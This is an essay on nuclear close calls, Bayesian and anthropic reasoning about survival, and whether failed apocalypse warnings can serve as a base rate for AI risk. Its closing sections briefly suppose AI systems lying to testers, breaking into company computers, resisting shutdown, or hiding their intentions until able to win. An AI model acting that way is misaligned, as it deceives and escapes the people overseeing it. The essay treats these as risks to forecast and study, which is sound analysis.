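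Petrov deserves his reputation for good judgement, but he was probably not the last barrier. Some of his success was also luck. He was covering for a sick colleague that night, and he happened to be an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. More worryingly, Forden suggests that the reflection could have looked like hundreds of missiles. Petrov and everyone above him would then have lost their best reason for doubt.

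### The disputed order on Okinawa

The most alarming story is also the worst documented. In *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, Ota (2015) reported the memories of John Bordne, who had served in an American missile crew on Okinawa. Tovish (2015) gave a longer version in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*.

Bordne says that early on 28 October 1962, his crew received a coded order to launch their four nuclear cruise missiles, and that all three parts of the code were correct. His captain, William Bassett, was suspicious because American forces had not gone to the highest state of alert, and because three of the four targets weren't in Russia. Bassett asked the operations centre to repeat the message, hoping that somebody would notice the mistake, but it came back unchanged. Another officer, whose targets were all in Russia, began to launch. Bassett had two armed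 airmen sent to shoot that officer if he went ahead without confirmation. Bassett then telephoned the major who had sent the order and demanded that he either raise the alert or cancel the order, and the major cancelled it.

If this is true, it was far more dangerous than the NORAD alarm, because a single obedient crew could have started a nuclear war. But many veterans don't believe it. The head of a missile veterans' association told a reporter by email that none of the members he had asked thought it had happened (Perkins and Tritten, 2015). Mindling, who maintained the same type of missile in Germany, makes more specific objections in *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025), a rebuttal first written in 2016. He found no record that the Pacific command ever went to the second-highest alert, as Bordne says it did. He also quotes a launch officer, who served on Okinawa later, as saying that crews had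 no launch keys and didn't know their targets.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The launch officer arrived in 1965, and procedures may have changed by then. The head of the veterans' association remembered having both keys and sealed pouches on an earlier missile system. Ota found a second veteran who confirmed the story, though only anonymously. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist at Princeton who had served with missile crews, told the article's publishers that crews had received real launch orders by mistake on other occasions, including in 1967.

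The missing records are a bigger problem. Bordne says the Air Force held an inquest and court-martialled the major. Both would have left paperwork, but he couldn't find any. Mindling allows that something unusual may have happened that night and grown in memory over fifty years. That seems the most likely explanation, so Okinawa should not count as a close call on a par with the others.

### Galef's 25 percent

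In the December 2021 podcast mentioned earlier, Julia Galef told Toby Ord that she would have given many of the famous close calls about a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. At those odds, it starts to look surprising that none did. Five would all pass without war 24 percent of the time, and ten only 6 percent. Galef said that this made her doubt her ability to estimate such risks. Ord agreed that very large total probabilities suggest a mistake, and said that people had written very little about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcome we know.

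So either we were lucky or the estimates are too high, which is close to the choice Mueller offered. We can weigh the two explanations with Bayes's theorem. Ten close calls would be about 16 times as likely to pass without a war if each had a 1 percent chance of escalating rather than a 25 percent chance. Someone who initially thought these two figures equally likely should end up about 94 percent confident in the lower one.

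Suppose instead that we start with no idea of the chance of escalation and treat every value from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After n close calls without a war, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2):

| Independent close calls without war | Chance of this if each had a 25% chance of war | Average estimate from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 14% |
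| 10 | 6% | 8% |
| 13 | 2% | 7% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1% |

After ten close calls without war, the estimated chance that the next one would lead to war is 8 percent. That is well below Galef's 25 percent but still alarming. Given the remaining uncertainty in that estimate, the chance that at least one of the next ten close calls would lead to war is 48 percent.

The uniform prior is a strange place to start, though, because it implies that before looking at the record, we should expect half of all close calls to end in nuclear war. Someone whose prior favoured low values and averaged 5 percent (with a weight at each chance p proportional to (1 − p)^18) would lower their estimate to 3.3 percent after ten close calls without a nuclear war. As with annual risks, much of the answer comes from the prior.

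### Are there really ten of them?

The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent and that each had the same chance of becoming a war. Neither is true.

A single component in NORAD's computers caused three false warnings in two weeks in 1980, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Because the warnings shared one fault, it would be wrong to count them as three trials. Similarly, if a nuclear war had begun around B-59 on 27 October 1962, there would have been no separate Okinawa incident to remember. Petrov's alarm came only weeks before Able Archer, the NATO exercise described earlier. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike that autumn, though "to varying degrees". Anything that made the Soviet leadership nervous would have made both incidents more dangerous.

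We can group the famous close calls into three episodes, in 1962, 1979–80 and 1983. If each had carried a 25 percent chance of war, there would still have been a 42 percent chance that all three passed peacefully, so the outcome is quite consistent with risks that high.

The close calls also don't have to be equally likely to lead to war. If one had a 25 percent chance of leading to war and nine others had 1 percent each, all ten would pass without war 69 percent of the time. Kennedy's estimate of at least one in three for the Cuban crisis as a whole could therefore have been right. The record is evidence against giving a similar figure to every incident on a long list.

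The length of any list of close calls depends on who compiles it. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. They leave out accidents with weapons, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they don't think misperception drove. More candidates keep emerging from archives. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an alarm on 3 October 1979, when William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, heard that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon and wondered how to spend his remaining four or five minutes. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported another alarm in March 1980, when the possible path of a missile launched near the Kuril Islands included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

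Counting more harmless incidents as close calls lowers the estimated chance that each one leads to war, but it doesn't make the Cold War any safer. With a uniform prior, ten close calls without a war give an estimate of about 8 percent each, or an average of 0.83 wars if we could run the period again. A hundred give about 1 percent each, or an average of 0.98 wars. A low average risk per close call may therefore only reflect how many harmless incidents were counted.

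The opposite mistake, exaggerating an incident, is at least as common. People remember incidents that make good stories, and the stories usually grow. NTI's list dates Yeltsin's opening of his nuclear briefcase over a Norwegian research rocket to June 1995, but the launch was in January. The error is trivial, but it suggests that nobody should assign a probability to an incident from a popular summary alone.

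### Luck, restraint and safeguards

Lewis and her co-authors think the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals, often disobeying protocol, prevented disaster several times, and that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than people had believed. Pelopidas and others object in particular to crediting nuclear deterrence with an outcome that may have depended on who was on duty.

The political scientist Scott Sagan worries for a different reason. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he regards false alarms as "normal accidents", meaning failures to be expected in any system this complicated. The officers of 1979 and 1980 coped well, but they might have been jumpier if the alarm had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension in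 1979 helped make people sceptical from the start.

Sagan also thinks that officials learn too little because they blame each alarm on a particular part or person. Events support him. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the error could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer without warning. Seven months later a chip costing 46 cents apparently caused another false warning of an attack. NORAD changed its software to catch that error, but three days later the new software did not immediately identify a similar one. Brown then told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

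The journalist Eric Schlosser has focused on accidents with the weapons themselves. In January 1961, the month the FAS newsletter printed C. P. Snow's warning about accidents, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. According to NTI, which draws on Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, one bomb went through most of the steps it would in a deliberate attack, and a single safety switch prevented the explosion. Snow was much closer to right than his critics usually admit. But Podvig thinks most accidental explosions probably would not have led to nuclear escalation.

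Mueller and the French strategist Bruno Tertrais give more credit to restraint and safeguards. They think leaders had very strong reasons not to start a nuclear war, and that leaders and their officers looked for reasons to doubt an alarm. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* argues that the false warnings never brought the United States close to war. It bases this on a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater's *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980), which Huessy says found that nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference.

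Both sides often interpret the same facts differently. Brown thought the 1979 alarm vindicated a system that lets human judgement override computers. Lewis and her co-authors think human judgement narrowly saved us from the system. A useful way to separate luck from safety is to ask whether whatever stopped the incident was there on purpose and would probably be there next time. The satellites and radars that contradicted NORAD's display were there on purpose, but the man who blocked Savitsky's stairway was there by chance. Arkhipov and Petrov fall in between. Armed forces try to promote people with good judgement, but only one of the four submarines had Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, on board.

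By that test, safeguards explain why most of the American false alarms did not lead to a launch, and luck played a much larger part at sea in 1962. The safeguards may also have weakened over time. Blair argued that this happened in the late 1970s, when American planners made launching under attack a standard option, which left less time to confirm that an attack was real. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could order a largely automatic strike if Soviet leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding.

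Historians can't yet settle the case of B-59. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* includes more than thirty formerly top-secret Russian defence ministry documents on the Cuban crisis, but in 2022 the National Security Archive was still waiting for Russia to declassify the files on the submarine operation. Even those files may not help much, because the submarine commanders' December 1962 report to Moscow doesn't mention the incident.

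### Near misses in industry

In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Turchin tries to avoid guessing by using figures from fields where accidents do happen. He cites industrial research that finds between 50 and 100 near misses for every accident, and other estimates of 300, 600 and 3,000. If nuclear close calls were similar, each would have had between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 3,000 chance of becoming a war, far below Galef's one in four.

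Turchin prefers the 1 in 100 figure and thinks there have been several dozen nuclear near misses. With fifty of them, the chance of avoiding war would be about 61 percent. In the comments he guesses that, because of secrecy, we know of only one in ten. With 500 near misses, the chance of avoiding war falls to 0.7 percent, but at 1 in 3,000 it would still be 85 percent. One commenter combined different ratios with different rates of near misses and got a chance of nuclear catastrophe per century ranging from 0.2 to 63 percent.

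So the comparison can support almost any conclusion, because nobody knows how many near misses there were or which industry nuclear weapons resemble. A factory's ratio also depends on what its managers ask people to report. If they want to hear about every loose bolt, there will be thousands of near misses for each accident, and if they want to hear only about explosions that almost happened, there may be very few. The famous nuclear cases are the worst that historians have found, and they probably had a higher chance of ending badly than the average industrial near miss. (Turchin includes Okinawa among the famous ones, which shows how uneven the list is.)

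The comparison shows only that a dozen close calls without a war don't need a special explanation, because in ordinary life it's normal for near misses to outnumber accidents by a hundred to one.

### Can close calls reveal a selection effect?

In the summary of his post, Turchin says that nuclear war was very probable and that we live in an improbable world where it didn't happen. But in the body, he rightly concludes that the near misses don't show that we survived because of observer selection.

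A long list of close calls is not a sign of selection. Suppose that close calls come at random, averaging twenty per Cold War, and that each has an even chance of killing everyone. Survivors will find about ten in their history, because worlds that happened to have fewer calls were more likely to last. If close calls average ten and almost all of them are harmless, survivors will also find about ten. But surviving had a 1 in 22,000 chance in the first case and was very likely in the second, so survival favours the second case for anyone who accepts it as evidence.

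Someone who rejects that can still learn from how far each incident got. In a simple model, a false alarm must get past the duty officers, a Threat Assessment Conference, a Missile Attack Conference and the president to cause a war. If each of these four barriers fails half the time, then among alarms that get past the duty officers without causing a war, 57 percent should stop at the first conference. If each fails one time in ten, 90 percent should stop there. Four American alarms with separate causes reached the first conference between October 1979 and June 1980, and all four stopped there. That outcome is about six times as likely if each barrier fails one time in ten as it is if each fails half the time.

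The anthropic shadow can't weaken this evidence, because the calculation is already conditional on no war having followed. Survivors could still have found a history in which many alarms reached the president before being stopped. The weak point is the assumption that all the barriers were equally good. A president with a few minutes to decide may be a much worse barrier than a radar operator, and we have hardly any evidence about this because so few alarms got that far.

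The anthropic shadow also doesn't affect the record of accidents like the one in North Carolina, because a nuclear explosion there, like limited nuclear use, would have left plenty of witnesses. If nuclear safeguards were generally poor and we had survived by luck, we should expect these smaller accidents to have caused nuclear explosions at the rate poor safeguards would produce. Yet no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident on a city or an airbase.

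## Can past false alarms serve as a base rate against warnings about AI?

People who dismiss warnings about AI usually list nuclear war with other predicted disasters that never came, and argue that since such warnings keep turning out wrong, the latest one probably will too. They are treating past false alarms as a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in cases of the same kind.

In *What can we expect from the 2020s?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker jokes that he has survived "a thermonuclear third world war", a population bomb and a civilisation-ending Y2K bug. He told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that people his age grew up hearing that a nuclear World War Three was inevitable, but that it never happened. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he complains that after decades of terror about nuclear war and overpopulation, people now also have to worry about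 AI turning them into raw materials.

The fullest version of the argument is Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor. He finds no popular fear that technology would end civilisation before the First World War. A few Victorian intellectuals worried about coal running out, but the public didn't care. The fear became widespread after 1918, and after 1945 people attached it to particular technologies, starting with the bomb. They first expected the explosions to end civilisation, then radioactive fallout, and from the 1980s nuclear winter. At different times people have also feared overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming, and now they fear AI. Landau-Taylor thinks the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse when it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years.

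Landau-Taylor has a stronger argument than the tally of failures. He thinks there is a huge audience for stories in which technology destroys us, so they spread whether or not the danger is real. If so, widespread alarm about AI is almost as likely in a world where AI is safe as in one where it isn't, and its likelihood ratio is close to one. Anyone who worries about AI mainly because many others do should worry less. But this doesn't answer a technical argument, and Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that it does. He says we should judge each prediction on its merits and insist on a complete argument that the disaster is coming soon, not just that it is possible.

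Other people who argue from failed predictions leave nuclear war out. Ryan Briggs, whose 2022 forum post prompted the reply *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, compared AI risk to religious prophecies that a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and that we will live in paradise if we prepare and die if we don't. As far as anyone knows, every such prophecy has been wrong, so he gives new ones almost no weight. One reader objected that a physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would have sounded just as strange, and they arrived three years later.

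The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, says that every important new technology has set off a panic about the end of the world or of society. His examples are electric light, cars, radio and the internet. He mentions nuclear weapons only as having helped end one world war and prevent another. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun making a similar case in a 2023 debate. In the quoted passages, he talks about writing, the printing press, trains and computers, but not nuclear weapons.

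### Nobody could have recorded a success

If a warning of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list compiled by living people will contain no successes, however good or bad the people giving the warnings were. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this argument, citing the anthropic shadow, and adds that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that began in a religious studies class, notes both that everyone who predicted the end of the world for an earlier year was wrong and that nobody could ever look back on a year in which such a prediction was right.

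Any living person was bound to find that no extinction warning had come true. But, as with the Cold War, if the warnings were false, someone was more likely to be alive to check. Suppose humanity has faced five independent warnings of extinction. We had about a 3 percent chance of surviving all five if each had an even chance of coming true, and a 59 percent chance if each had a 10 percent chance. Our survival favours the second possibility by about 19 to 1.

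A commenter named Toby made this point under the post, using a coin and a painted tile in place of disasters and extinction. The post's author answered that killing people makes a difference. Suppose an assassin murders everyone who is about to flip more heads than average, and tells you so. If you live, you know your count of heads is biased.

A simpler assassin, who kills anyone who gets even one head in five flips, shows why this doesn't help. As in the earlier game where heads meant death, he determines who survives to report a result but doesn't affect how the coins land. Five tails are therefore just as good evidence that the coin rarely lands heads as they would be without him.

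(Briggs turned up in the comments and said he agreed about the anthropic reasoning, though it always unsettled him a bit. He conceded more than he needed to.)

Another blogger simulated 100,000 worlds to try to measure the distortion. Disasters of different sizes struck them at random, killing anything from 2 percent of the population to everyone. The blogger then compared the true rate of each kind of disaster with the rate an average inhabitant would find in her own world's history. The two rates were surprisingly close, except for disasters that killed everyone. When the worst disasters also did lasting damage to population growth, inhabitants found about half as many of the worst survivable disasters as the true rate implied. The blogger concluded that it is a fallacy to expect to be fine because we've been fine before.

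The simulation starts from a known rate and calculates what survivors will see, as the supervolcano model did. For the reason Thomas gave, it doesn't show that survivors should raise their estimates. The blogger also thinks that even an all-out nuclear war probably wouldn't wipe us out, so by the simulation's results, the nuclear record should be only mildly distorted.

The same goes for most of the alarms on Landau-Taylor's list. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the idea that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. If it had, billions would have survived to notice, so the survivorship reply can't explain away that failed prediction, or any other failed prediction of a disaster short of extinction.

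### What five failures are worth

So failed warnings are evidence against new ones. One way to estimate how much is to treat each warning as a trial with the same unknown chance of coming true, as with the close calls. A uniform prior again gives the next warning a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures, but starting there means expecting half of all extinction warnings to be correct. A more realistic prior might average 10 percent, with a weight at each chance p proportional to (1 − p)^8. After n failures, its average falls to 1 ÷ (n + 10).

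| Independent warnings that failed | Chance that the next comes true, uniform prior | Chance that the next comes true, prior averaging 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 20 | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9% |

After five false alarms, the person who started at 10 percent is at 7 percent. If the survivorship reply were completely right, she would still be at 10. The dispute about missing observers therefore changes her estimate by only about three percentage points, which is little reason to become either relaxed or alarmed about AI.

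Nuclear fear on its own is even weaker evidence, because it is only one entry on the list. One failure lowers her estimate from 10 percent to 9.

A short run of false alarms is weak evidence against a new warning, because such a run is likely even if warnings of this kind are occasionally right. If one warning in ten comes true, there is a 59 percent chance that five in a row will be false alarms. If one in a hundred comes true, the chance is 95 percent. Five false alarms therefore favour the one-in-a-hundred view by only 1.6 to 1. They are strong evidence only against the view that such warnings are usually right.

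Briggs gets close to zero by using a much longer list. There may well have been a hundred failed prophets, and that many failures would bring either prior down to about 1 percent. But this only works if a prediction about machines and a prediction about the Second Coming have the same chance of being right. Someone who thinks the religious prophecies aren't evidence about AI has to leave them out, and then has only a handful of cases left.

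Even a well-chosen base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about AI itself can easily matter more than anything on the list. Suppose you start with a 7 percent chance, or odds of about 1 to 14, and then find technical evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real. The odds become 5 to 14, and the probability rises to 26 percent. If the evidence is instead five times as likely if the danger is not real, the probability falls to about 1.4 percent.

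### Who chose the cases?

These calculations also assume that the five warnings are a fair sample. Andreessen and LeCun didn't claim that they were, and someone looking for examples of silly panics seems unlikely to choose a fair sample.

*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* mainly objects that lists of past false alarms include only technologies that turned out to be safe. The bias it describes comes from how these examples are selected, not from missing observers. LeCun's examples all turned out to be safe, which is why people now laugh at the warnings about them. Such lists leave out airships, because the people who warned against using them for mass transport were right. They also leave out the food additives that caused cancer and the pesticides that poisoned people. Arguing that AI is safe by comparing it with safe technologies assumes that it belongs with them.

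The post's author points out in the comments that one could just as easily start from airships and conclude that AI is a death trap.

This kind of survivorship bias distorts the evidence far more than the anthropic kind. Suppose there have been fifty famous warnings about new technology. A critic can easily find five that failed, whether 10 percent or 90 percent of the fifty came true. Since he can produce the same list at either rate, its likelihood ratio is one. David had the same problem when he looked for centenarians and found that they had healthy hearts. If the critic had instead drawn five warnings at random, the chance that all of them failed would have been about 58 percent if 10 percent of the fifty came true, and about one in two million if 90 percent did.

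In a marginal note on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs asks whether anybody has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people appear in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old panics that Andreessen recommends. Andreessen admits that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, but he doesn't list those technologies alongside the ones he likes.

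A blog post from 2024 makes the same complaint about someone who had argued that people once feared coffee, coffee was fine, and so AI will be fine. People also worried about things that then went badly, and often they didn't worry nearly enough, as with tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use failed panics as a rule of thumb, you would have to show that they are more common than disasters people ignored, and nobody has done the counting. (Even coffee is a poor example. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.)

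The blogger is also uneasy about one of his own side's favourite stories. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. People who worry about AI like to repeat this when someone calls superintelligence impossible. But like the coffee example, it is a single hand-picked case, and it shows only that experts are sometimes wrong.

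In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and his colleagues reviewed 88 cases in which someone had accused governments of regulating a danger that didn't exist, and concluded that only four were false alarms. According to Irish Environment, the four were the American swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight, and there was evidence of a real risk in about a third of the 88. Hansen and Tickner later covered the subject in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a European Environment Agency series that is mostly about the opposite mistake, in which nobody acted on early warnings.

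Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the exercise was an excellent idea but argued that the team used questionable criteria and called many highly uncertain risks "real". This is a fair worry, because a broad enough definition of a real risk would leave no false alarms.

The 88 cases can't supply the missing base rate. The team started from accusations of false alarm, so their list, like Andreessen's, isn't a random sample of warnings. A warning about a sweetener also has little bearing on a warning about extinction. The study does suggest that people are quick to call something a false alarm without checking.

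### What counts as a false alarm?

Even with a complete list, someone would have to mark each warning right or wrong, which is hard when a warning was partly right, as some warnings of a second world war were. Landau-Taylor quotes Frederick Seymour Cocks, a member of parliament, who said in 1932 that if disarmament failed, nations would begin another arms race on land, at sea and in the air, and that war would follow. He was right about that, but he also expected civilisation to crack under the strain. Baldwin, in the speech Mueller mocks, foresaw that bombers would attack cities but wrongly thought they would wipe out European civilisation.

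On Landau-Taylor's figures, the war killed about seven percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. The warning was wrong if it meant that civilisation would end, but it was one of the best predictions of the century if it meant that another great war was coming and would be horrific. Counting it as a success changes the record from none in five to one in five. With the prior averaging 10 percent, this raises the estimated chance that the next warning is right from 7 percent to 13 percent.

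A critic can fairly say that this mixes up two things, since nobody doubts that wars happen, and the AI warning he objects to is about extinction. But if only warnings of extinction count, he has to remove trains and electric light from his own list. Nobody seems to have argued that trains would end the world. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting would drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead electric wires because the wires had killed several people, including a lineman called John Feeks, who died in full view of a crowd.

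In the interwar example, Cocks and Baldwin correctly predicted the event but overestimated how bad it would be. If that is typical, we should discount the predicted severity of a catastrophe more than its predicted likelihood. Someone convinced by the case for some AI catastrophe could still reasonably doubt that it would kill everyone.

Some warnings that are counted as false alarms were about problems that people solved. Landau-Taylor lists smog, acid rain and ozone-depleting chemicals among the failed apocalypses, and he says that the normal operation of industry was able to deal with pollution. But he also says that most wealthy countries made the necessary improvements compulsory in the 1970s. A warning isn't a false alarm if people prevent the harm by acting on it. The Y2K bug, one of Pinker's examples, raises the same difficulty. Programmers had been fixing it for more than a decade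 before the public heard about it, though plenty of small businesses seem to have done very little and had few problems.

Nuclear war is different again, because nobody has solved it. The war people warned about in 1955 could still happen next week. The absence of war so far rules out the confident predictions, but it fits well enough with a risk of 1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of no war in thirty years, the upper end of Landau-Taylor's twenty or thirty, is 74 percent, so the public would usually have got bored with a true warning. Their boredom reflects their patience and shouldn't be counted in a base rate.

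Landau-Taylor's three nuclear apocalypses are really one. The blast, the fallout and the nuclear winter were all supposed to follow from a nuclear war, and the absence of that war didn't test any of them. He does have separate evidence about nuclear winter. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than the models implied. This evidence is useful in the unsettled scientific dispute about soot, but its value doesn't depend on whether other predictions have failed.

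People have already called some AI warnings failures, sometimes much too early. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern neural networks, predicted AI smarter than humans within five to twenty years. Nobody can call that wrong before 2043. Groups that wanted strict rules for models above some size weren't necessarily predicting disaster without them, but other critics count their warnings as failures because companies released models of that size without a catastrophe. Someone who thought that each of five new models had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should have expected all five to turn out fine, since the chance of that was 77 percent.

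She can't keep saying this indefinitely, though. If her view were right, the chance of seeing fifty harmless models in a row would be about one in thirteen, and if she never lowers her estimate in response to such evidence, she isn't really estimating. The same applies to forecasters who refuse to give any dates. Landau-Taylor is right that careful writers who only describe possible scenarios can never be wrong, and they can't expect much credit for that.

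### Do nuclear war and AI have anything in common?

An insurer can use young drivers' accidents to set the premium for another young driver because those accidents have common causes, such as inexperience and showing off. Similarly, failed warnings can serve as a base rate for warnings about AI only if they share some cause.

The past alarms may have been false because of the people who gave them. Perhaps intellectuals are prone to predicting the end of the world, or, as Andreessen suggests, some of them are paid to. Andreessen has money at stake himself, as a technology investor. This is the most plausible link between the nuclear case and AI, and it's the one Landau-Taylor relies on. But it also means the failures aren't independent. Ehrlich, who made overpopulation famous, later became one of the chief organisers of the campaign about nuclear winter. If two alarms failed because the same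 man was behind both, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. If the five cases amount to three, the estimate for the next warning rises from 7 percent to 8.

The other possible cause is that humans are perhaps better at handling dangerous technology than pessimists think, with the long nuclear peace as an example. There may be something in this, but although leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons in war, they still built them, and had tens of thousands by the peak of the Cold War. The best-known warning about AI, which Landau-Taylor traces to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a sufficiently intelligent system would by default wipe us out in pursuit of its own goals. On that view, the dangerous step is building the system. The nuclear record therefore offers little comfort to someone who accepts the warning, though someone who thinks AI will stay an ordinary tool,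 harmful only when a person decides to use it that way, can reasonably take more.

Cars, trains and electricity became safe in another way, through trial and error. A commenter on *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* points out that engines kept catching fire until engineers worked out how to stop it. At worst, he says, "you burn down Chicago". He thinks people could make AI safe the same way if they can try many designs and clean up after the bad ones. The argument for doom is that one bad design might be capable enough to stop anyone from trying again.

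The real disagreement seems to be about whether people can recover from AI's failures, and no count of past panics can settle that. If they can, the history of engines and wiring is a good guide. But that history includes only technologies whose failures people could recover from, so it is a poor guide if AI's first serious failure could be the last.

### Warnings that leave witnesses

Most of the things people fear from AI would leave people alive to report them, as limited nuclear use would. For example, a system might lie to its testers, break into a company's computers or resist being switched off. Anthropic arguments therefore give no reason to discount either failed or successful forecasts of such events.

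Short-term predictions also avoid the problem with hand-picked lists, provided they are written down beforehand and all of them are scored. If a forecaster predicts that a certain kind of model will deceive its testers in a certain kind of test, we can find out within months whether she was right. We could learn much more about her judgement from a record of such predictions than from the fate of Paul Ehrlich's.

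Small failures can't settle everything, just as the lack of limited nuclear use couldn't, because some disasters have no limited stage. A mistaken launch of every missile at once has none, and neither would an AI system that hid its intentions until it was able to win. A quiet record would be weak evidence against that danger, since a successful deceiver would produce one too. But a person who makes this argument should say which failures she does expect to see first. If she expects none, no evidence could count against her warning, and sceptics are entitled to treat it much as Briggs treats a prophecy.
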